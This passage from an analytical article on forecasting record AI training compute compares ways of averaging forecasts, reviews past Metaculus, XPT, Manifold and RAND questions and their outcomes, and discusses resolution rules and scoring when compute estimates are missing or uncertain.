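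The first step adds the variance from the forecasters' disagreement to the variance from their own uncertainty. In the example, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude. The second step follows because averaging quantiles is like averaging quantities that always rise and fall together, and the standard deviation of such an average can't exceed the average of the standard deviations. The width of the averaged curve therefore doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are.

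### Which average forecasts better

A narrower curve is an improvement only if the wider one was too wide. Even when every forecaster is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities tends to make the curve too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles, using growth and inflation forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaged quantiles did better both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident.

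That advantage looks less secure in later data. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, repeated the comparison with American forecasts up to the end of 2023 and added a similar survey by the European Central Bank. The table gives the average continuous ranked probability score in hundredths of a percentage point, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
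|---|---|---|
| US growth | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| US inflation | 36.4 | 35.9 |
| Euro-area growth | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| Euro-area inflation | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| Euro-area unemployment | 22.6 | 23.2 |

Averaged quantiles scored better than averaged probabilities only on American inflation, and no gap was larger than 3%. In forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, averaged quantiles scored 5.5% better for the national total but 5% worse on average across all 52 series, which included the states and the District of Columbia.

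Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the curves along a slanted line, with the angle based on past results. It did slightly better than either method on both American economic series. But a panel forecasting the largest training run of 2028 has few past forecasts to base the angle on.

Cooke has stronger evidence against averaging quantiles, from 49 studies in which 530 experts also answered 580 questions with known answers from their fields. For each study, Cooke tested whether the true values fell between the combined quantiles about as often as they should. At the 5% level, the test rejected averaged quantiles in 28 studies and averaged probabilities in 2. In a study of oil with six experts and 20 test questions, averaged probabilities passed easily, while the result for averaged quantiles would occur by chance about twice in ten billion tries.

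Averaging the medians also gave worse estimates than taking the median of the averaged probabilities. The mean error was 1,472 times the true value for the first method and 3.8 times for the second. A few enormous misses must account for most of this difference, because the geometric mean errors, which such misses affect much less, were 0.63 and 0.43 times the true value. Averaging the medians on a logarithmic scale would presumably have prevented some of the error.

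Cooke's results may differ from Lichtendahl and colleagues' because of the individual experts. Only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts would have passed the same test alone. If everyone's intervals are too narrow, averaging their quantiles gives an interval that is also too narrow, while averaging their probabilities widens it and partly corrects the error. Averaging quantiles can do better when the individual forecasts have large biases, as it did in a 2017 study by Busetti reported in the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

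Averaging probabilities seems the safer default for compute. People's 90% intervals are usually too narrow, and a planner loses more from ignoring a possible 10^29.5 FLOP training run than from using a curve that is slightly too wide. The case is weaker if people assigned probabilities to bins, since that method tends to produce wider distributions.

Averaging quantiles is clearly right for a different task, interpolating between dates. Suppose a forecaster gives distributions for the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, and the analyst wants one for the end of 2028. In the hypothetical grid, the 2027 and 2029 distributions have centres of 10^27.8 and 10^29.2 and standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.65. Averaging their quantiles gives a centre of 10^28.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as in the running example. Averaging their probabilities gives a standard deviation of 0.87, which would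 make the 2028 forecast more uncertain than the 2029 one. Cooke makes the same point about the spread of a pollutant at different distances downwind.

### Means and medians

An analyst can also take the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each threshold instead of the mean. With an odd number of forecasters, the vertical and horizontal medians are the same curve. For example, most of the panel gives at least a 70% chance of a record at or below 10^29 exactly when most of the panel has a 70% quantile at or below 10^29, because the same people make up both majorities. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. Taylor and Meng credit a 2013 proof to Hora and colleagues.

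The median limits the influence of extreme answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some researchers gave the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000. A few extreme answers can make the mean of such quantiles useless. They affect the mean of probabilities much less, because a probability can't exceed 100%. AI Impacts used the mean probability at each year in its own analyses.

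Adamczewski used the median instead of the mean, but expressed very low confidence that this was an improvement. For every milestone compared, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, so its probability was concentrated in a narrower range of years. Adamczewski's main curve also combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used a more flexible fit. It reached 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The earlier mean curves reached 80% in 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations.

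*Forecasting AI Progress* used a third method, taking the median of each of the two parameters of the researchers' fitted gamma curves. The team had planned to average probabilities but switched, citing evidence that the new method was more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. With the switch, the combined curve became steeper, but the 50% date, 2060, barely changed. Some of the steepness probably comes from the gamma curves' assumption that human-level AI will eventually arrive.

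For compute, the median has a serious drawback in the upper tail. If a third forecaster, centred on 10^28.2 with the same standard deviation, joins the earlier pair, the three chances of passing 10^29.5 are, from lowest to highest, 0.1%, 0.5% and 15.9%. The mean is 5.5%, but the median is 0.5%, so the one forecaster who takes a huge run seriously has almost no effect on the median.

The median can also jump when a panel is split. If five of nine people give a 2% chance and four give 90%, the median is 2%. If one of the five switches to 90%, the median becomes 90%, while the mean only moves from 41% to 51%. Adamczewski found such a split in researchers' probabilities of full automation of labour by 2080, with one cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

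Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For the original pair, it gives a 1.6% chance of passing 10^29.5. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability zero, and people often answer 0% or 100% at the ends of a ladder. For the same reason, Adamczewski couldn't use this method.

No single curve shows how much the panel disagrees, so Adamczewski shades a band covering the middle half of the individual curves. By 2048, the band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation, while the combined curve gives 20%. A compute forecast could show the same kind of band at each threshold.

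### How the format picks the method

In practice, the question format often determines the averaging method by default. Ladders and bins produce probabilities for shared thresholds or ranges, which an analyst can average directly. Quantile questions produce values at shared probabilities, which can also be averaged directly. Using the other method means filling in each person's whole curve first, which requires more assumptions.

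The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the forecasts of deaths, asked each team for 23 quantiles. It first averaged the teams' quantiles, then switched to their median in July 2020 and to a weighted average in November 2021. Cooke notes that researchers often average quantiles simply because it requires no extra assumptions, though Cooke knows of no guidance that recommends it.

This default can look like an effect of the question format. Suppose a designer gives ladders to one panel and quantile questions to another. Both panels consist of the two forecasters centred on 10^28 and 10^29, and everyone reports their beliefs perfectly. If the designer averages each set of answers directly, the ladder panel gives an 8.0% chance of passing 10^29.5 and the quantile panel gives 2.3%. The designer might conclude that quantile questions make people think huge runs are less likely, even though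 both panels hold the same beliefs. A fair comparison requires turning both sets of answers into full curves and averaging them in the same direction. AI Impacts has to fit curves anyway, because its surveys use both formats.

The choice of correction can also restrict the choice of average. After isotonic regression, the ladder at the start of this section has 58% at both 10^28.5 and 10^29, so its cumulative distribution is flat at 42% between them. Any value in that range could be the 42% quantile, and Taylor and Meng point out that horizontal averaging fails when a curve has a flat stretch. An analyst who plans to average quantiles can sort the answers instead of using isotonic regression. Sorting creates no new ties, but ties in the forecaster's original answers will still cause this problem.

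## Compute questions put to forecasters since 2020 and how they resolved

Since at least 2020, forecasters have answered questions about the largest training runs in most of the formats described so far. Few of their forecasts can be compared with an outcome, because some questions are still open and others could not be resolved as written.

### A forecast of a forecast

In June 2020, the research nonprofit Ought used Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) to ask what a person identified only as Buck would predict, once well informed, for the compute of the largest training run before 2030. Forecasting lasted eight days and the answer was due before the end of July, so forecasters didn't have to wait until 2030 for it. To answer well, they needed to know about Buck as well as compute, much as LEAP's later question required knowledge of its panel.

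The median forecast from 23 people was 12.3, with quartiles of 9.0 and 16.4. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so there is no way to tell how accurate the forecasts were. The displayed numbers have no unit. The median is 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP if they are base-10 logarithms of petaFLOPS-days, or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP if they are natural logarithms.

### The largest run, in petaFLOPS-days

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 and covers several dates. For each date, a forecaster draws a whole probability curve, and the site combines the curves. The question was part of a tournament with cash prizes, which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Two dates have both a result and a combined forecast from the time when forecasting closed:

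| | January 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from forecast to result | About a year | About 22 months |
| Forecasters | 42 | 31 |
| Lower quartile (petaFLOPS-days) | 8,400 | 26,900 |
| Median | 16,200 | 57,300 |
| Upper quartile | 31,600 | 116,700 |
| Result | 13,500 | 31,700 |

The medians were too high by 20% and 81% (0.08 and 0.26 orders of magnitude), and each result fell in the middle half of its forecast. If the curves were roughly lognormal, their standard deviations were 0.43 and 0.47 orders of magnitude. The running example has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude at a horizon of about two years, so it is about as wide as a real crowd's forecast over a similar period.

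The second result depended heavily on the date. The record in February 2023 was 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the crowd's upper quartile was almost exactly 10^25. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later, and according to the background notes to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), models have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP since at least that release. With a deadline one month later, the same forecast would have looked too low instead of too high. GPT-4 had presumably finished training by mid-February, so a question that counted secret runs might also have resolved differently.

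These forecasts are easy to match with the wrong results. Metaculus shows a median forecast of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days with the January 2022 result of 13,500, which makes the forecast 25% too high. (This median differs slightly from the one in the table because the site combines forecasts in more than one way.) Another display on the site puts the same median next to a final result of 321,000, which would make it too low by a factor of 19. That result, equal to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, must belong to a date after February 2023, because the record was still lower then and can only rise.

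Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, concluded that the forecasters overestimated progress in compute and underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. This is weak evidence about training runs, because only two of the ten resolved compute questions were about them. The other eight covered supercomputers and graphics cards. The largest errors came from a jump in graphics-card prices after the pandemic, which has little to do with how much compute a leading developer will use.

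The last date is due to resolve at the end of 2030. Metaculus gives a lower quartile of 7.02 million petaFLOPS-days (6.1 × 10^26 FLOP), a median of 71.9 million (6.2 × 10^27 FLOP) and an upper quartile of 1.1 billion (9.5 × 10^28 FLOP). Forecasting closed in March 2025, and Astra has apparently passed the lower quartile already. The record would reach the median at the end of 2030 if it grew by about 57% a year from Astra's level, but it has recently grown fivefold a year. If fivefold growth continued, the record would reach about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, almost ten times the upper quartile.

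### The highest estimated compute, in FLOP

A newer Metaculus question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), covers a series of years and had attracted 98 forecasters by mid-2026. Its writers changed the unit. They also added the word "estimated", so the published estimate settles the question even if the true figure is different.

One Metaculus listing shows 5 × 10^26 FLOP beside this question without a label. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it could be the result, but it could also be the crowd's forecast for a later year. Anyone using the figure should first check which it is.

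Forecasts on related questions on the site fit the trend poorly. One question is how much more compute the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will have used than the largest from an authoritarian country, as of January 2030. By mid-2026, 28 people had forecast a gap of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Astra used about 25 times that amount. For the gap to be so small, the largest model from an authoritarian country would need at least 96% as much compute as the largest from a non-authoritarian country. More likely, many forecasters haven't updated their old forecasts.

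Another question, Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, concerns the largest training run before the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%. Eight forecasters gave an estimate of 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, with a range from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39. The range spans more than ten orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows when, or whether, such growth will happen.

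### Forecasts of what a run will cost

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and the rest were experts. For one question, participants gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for spending on compute, rather than the number of operations, in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

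Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median superforecaster, among the 31 or 32 who answered, expected record spending on a training run to reach $35 million by the end of 2024. The median expert expected $60 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million, so the record passed the superforecasters' median at least a year early.

Hadshar quotes the teams' written reasons, which help explain the low figures. Several forecasters thought training costs had stayed near $10 million for years. One team noted that on the older trend, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others expected a shortage of training text or cuts in technology companies' budgets. Many therefore multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. The forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply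 that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

The error looks smaller when measured in FLOP. The superforecasters' separate forecast of chip prices implied about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, so $35 million would buy 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The record at the end of 2024 was at least Llama 3's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and, on Epoch AI's data, below 10^26. The implied forecast was therefore too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 4. The comparison is rough because the price question was about retail chips and the product of two medians needn't be the median of the product.

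Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the opposite error. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were a $1 billion run and 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times the estimate for Grok 4. (Cotra became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025 after making that forecast.)

The XPT question also counted unreleased models. Cotra thought the most expensive run was likely to be unreleased and might cost two to eight times as much as the largest released one. The superforecasters' summaries don't mention this possibility, and Hadshar can't tell whether the superforecasters disagreed, overlooked it or misunderstood the rules. When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reported that participants had underestimated AI progress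 on benchmarks, but it gave no result for compute spending.

A similar question, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following* (2023), has done better so far. The first year to resolve came in at $178 million, compared with a forecast median of $128 million and quartiles of $60 million and $214 million. But the question's range stops at $1 billion, which is too low for later years. For the last year, Metaculus shows a lower quartile of $919 million and a median at the limit. More than half of the probability is therefore above $1 billion, and the forecast doesn't show whether people expect $1 billion or $10 billion.

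### Ranges and single thresholds

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions written by other users, *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* concerned the best model with freely available weights on 1 July 2025. It offered ranges about half an order of magnitude wide, from below 10^24 to above 10^29 FLOP. The favourite, at 33%, was 3 × 10^25 to 10^26. The next range on the list, at 25%, was 3 × 10^26 to 10^27. No range covered 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, so a trader who expected 2 × 10^26 had no matching range to bet on. The question also wasn't about record training compute, since the best model needn't be the one trained with the most.

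The same site has single-threshold questions on whether a run in China will exceed a given size by a given year. Together they form a partial grid:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Before 2025 | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77% | – | 82% | – | – | – |
| 10^26 | – | 57% | 85% | 85% | 82% | – |
| 10^27 | – | – | – | 44% | – | 66% |

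Two pairs of probabilities are in the wrong order. Before 2027, 10^26 has a higher probability than 10^25, and the probability of passing 10^26 falls from 85% to 82% when the deadline is a year later. Both reversals are only 3 percentage points. Each scores about 0.002 on the scale that Paleka and colleagues use for language models, far below their cut-off of 0.01. The 66% comes from an earlier Manifold display, which also gave 44% for 10^27 before 2028.

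A trader could guarantee a profit of at least 3 cents on each pair of $1 tickets by betting against the first reversal. That is little reward for correcting the prices, because the profit is in play money and the stake is tied up until the questions resolve.

The Metaculus question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that some model had used at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Thirty-two forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025 without stating a reason on the page. President Trump revoked the Biden order requiring developers to report runs above 10^26 that same day, which would explain the decision. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 appeared the following month. The forecasters may have been right about compute, but they got no credit because the question depended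 on a government finding.

Since September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative has been asking forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities for American and non-American developers. These don't have to add up to 100% because both groups could succeed.

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, asked about the capacity of large data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This implies growth of about 17% a year, far slower than training compute has grown. The paper's highlights include no question about FLOP. To convert the capacity forecast into a forecast of compute for the largest training run, an analyst would also need the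 share of capacity that one run can use, the efficiency of the chips and the length of the run.

The table compares the main questions. "Curve" means that forecasters drew a full distribution.

| Quantity | Format | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buck's prediction of the largest run before 2030 | Curve | 23 | Median 12.3, no unit | Ambiguous |
| Largest run by January 2022 | Curve | 42 | Median 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
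| Largest run by February 2023 | Curve | 31 | Median 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cost of the largest experiment by end of 2024 | Five quantiles | 31–32 superforecasters | Median $35 million | Already $60 million in 2023 (estimate) |
| Cost of the most expensive run, first year | Curve | 25 on the whole question | Median $128 million | $178 million |
| US finding of a 10^26 run before 2026 | One threshold | 32 | 90% | Annulled |
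| Any 10^27 run before June 2027 | One threshold | – | – | Open |

In the three curve questions with usable results, the median forecast was within a factor of two of the outcome. Outside estimates of compute can also be wrong by about a factor of two, so some of the apparent forecasting error may be error in the estimated outcome. Separating the two would require better disclosure of training compute.

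### When developers disclose nothing

Public records often lack compute estimates for the AI systems that matter most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 systems with open weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for an analysis of compute and capability, so the proportions describe only that sample.

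These gaps bias any question that resolves from the largest entry in a database, because the largest runs are mostly closed. If each closed run above a threshold had an independent 8-in-27 chance of getting a compute estimate, the chance that at least one appeared in the database would be 30% with one such run, 65% with three, and 83% with five. The real chances are probably lower soon after a run first crosses a threshold, because missing estimates are concentrated among recent systems. Costa also warns against treating missing compute figures as random.

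Estimates can also be published late. The public estimate of Astra's training compute came out in October 2026, about a month after the model's release and two months after the audit. It is 9 × 10^26 FLOP, just below the RAND question's threshold.

How likely is it that Astra really used more than 10^27? Take the estimate as the median of a lognormal distribution whose 90% range runs from half the estimate to twice it. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then

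log₁₀(2) / 1.645 = 0.183.

The threshold is log₁₀(10/9) = 0.046 orders of magnitude above the estimate, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The chance that the true value exceeds the threshold is 1 − Φ(0.25), or about 40%. It would be 44% if the 90% range were a factor of three either way, and 17% if the range were a factor of 1.2.

In cases like this, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules give precedence to a developer's own statement, followed by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI rates its estimates from "confident" to "speculative", but the ratings don't affect how the question resolves. An estimate of 9 × 10^26 therefore counts as below the threshold, despite the 40% chance that the true figure is above it. If OpenAI stated that Astra used 1.1 × 10^27, the model would count as above the threshold.

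If a developer releases a model without compute information, the administrators wait for Epoch AI to estimate it. In that case, they consult other experts only if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. The rules set no limit on the wait, so they don't cover the case where Epoch AI keeps publishing but never estimates that model, which the audit suggests could happen.

Once there is a qualifying estimate, the question resolves as of the model's publication date. Forecasts made after that date don't count, so forecasters can't gain by reacting to a model that has already passed the threshold. The initiative will also void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had used 10^27. For Grok 4, estimated at 5 × 10^26, the same factor-of-two range gives a 5% chance that it used that much. Voiding is fair to people who relied on the public figures,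 but it gives no credit to anyone who correctly suspected that the figures were too low.

The ambiguity over Astra may not matter for long. If the record grows fivefold a year, it will reach nearly 3 × 10^27 by the deadline, far enough above the threshold that a twofold error wouldn't change the answer. The ambiguity would matter if growth stalled, which is when forecasters who had predicted a stall would most want an accurate resolution.

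### Three ways to settle an uncertain outcome

Resolving a question with a named database gives it one definite answer, and forecasters know in advance where to look. However, they must predict the database's entry as well as the size of the training run, and the maintainers may revise the entry or close the project. Naming a backup source and setting a fixed date for reading the entry reduce these risks.

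A waiting period gives developers and outside researchers time to publish. It helps least when an estimate is close to the threshold. If six months of extra evidence left Astra's estimate at 9 × 10^26 but narrowed the 90% range to a factor of 1.3 either way, the true value would still have a 25% chance of being above 10^27. Waiting also delays feedback, and some developers will never disclose anything. Setting a deadline and a rule for what happens after it would fill the gap in the RAND rules.

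The third option is to **score against a probability**. Instead of ruling yes or no, the resolver gives a probability r that the run passed the threshold. A forecaster who answered q then receives the average of the two possible penalties:

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q².

The table shows the penalty for four forecasts of whether Astra's compute would exceed 10^27. Lower is better.

| Forecast | If ruled yes | If ruled no | Scored against 40% |
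|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

A yes-or-no ruling puts the scores of the 90% and 10% forecasts 0.80 points apart, and a small revision to the estimate can reverse which one scores better. Scoring both against the resolver's probability of 40% cuts the gap to 0.16, which better reflects how little the evidence favours either forecaster. Forecasters still score best on average by reporting what they believe, provided they expect the resolver's probability to be well calibrated. A prediction market can do the same by paying 40 cents on each $1 ticket.

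It is hard to find someone to supply r. Estimates in databases often have no error range, so someone has to assume one, and the choice changes the answer, as the 17% and 44% above show. A resolver with a stake in the result could also bias r more easily than a yes-or-no resolution. Publishing the estimate, its error range and the calculation before the question opens would make this harder.

A ladder makes the choice of remedy less important. With the same estimate and factor-of-two range for Astra, the chance that the truth is above each rung is:

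| Rung (FLOP) | Chance that Astra's compute was higher |
|---|---|
| 10^26.5 | 99.3% |
| 10^26.75 | 86.8% |
| 10^27 | 40.1% |
| 10^27.25 | 5.3% |
| 10^27.5 | 0.1% |

When questions cover a series of compute thresholds spaced half an order of magnitude apart, only the resolution of the 10^27 FLOP question is in serious doubt, and the others can resolve normally. Asking only about 10^27 FLOP leaves no other questions to use if that one can't be resolved.

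### How rung spacing weights the score

The ranked probability score sums the squared gaps between the forecast cumulative probability and the outcome at each threshold. With d thresholds per order of magnitude, an error spanning half an order of magnitude counts about d/2 times. Doubling the number of thresholds in one region therefore doubles the penalty for errors there without changing the penalty elsewhere.

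This can change who wins. Take the forecaster in the running example, centred on 10^28.5 FLOP, and a more cautious one centred on 10^27.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The record turns out to be 10^28.2, slightly closer to the first forecaster's centre. Each ladder below has seven rungs between 10^27 and 10^30. The weighted score multiplies each squared gap by the stretch of the scale that its rung represents, which is half the distance between the rungs on either side of it. (An end rung gets half the distance to its only neighbour.)

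| Rungs (exponents) | Example, unweighted | Cautious, unweighted | Example, weighted | Cautious, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 27.5, 28, 28.5, 29, 29.5, 30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 27, 28, 28.25, 28.5, 28.75, 29, 30 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 27, 27.25, 27.5, 27.75, 28, 29, 30 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

With evenly spaced thresholds, the example forecaster scores better than the cautious one. In the second set, the thresholds are clustered just above the outcome, where the example forecaster put too much probability, so the cautious forecaster scores much better. In the third set, they are clustered below the outcome, which exaggerates the example forecaster's lead.

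Weighting puts the example forecaster ahead on all three ladders, but it can't recover information about a range where a ladder has no rungs. With very closely and evenly spaced rungs, the weighted scores would be 0.19 and 0.24, but the third ladder still gives 0.04 and 0.35 because it has no rung between 10^28 and 10^29. If errors in one region matter more, for example near a legal threshold, a designer can leave the score unweighted, but should choose that emphasis before seeing any forecasts.

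Ranking forecasters on whatever public questions exist creates the same problem. Four of Manifold's eight questions about China use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a trader who misjudges China's progress around that level loses on up to four questions, while one who is equally wrong about 10^27 loses on only two.

When rungs are closely spaced, a single error in the official estimate can also make several of them resolve wrongly. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, two or three rungs resolve wrongly when they are an eighth of an order of magnitude apart, compared with at most one when they are half an order apart.
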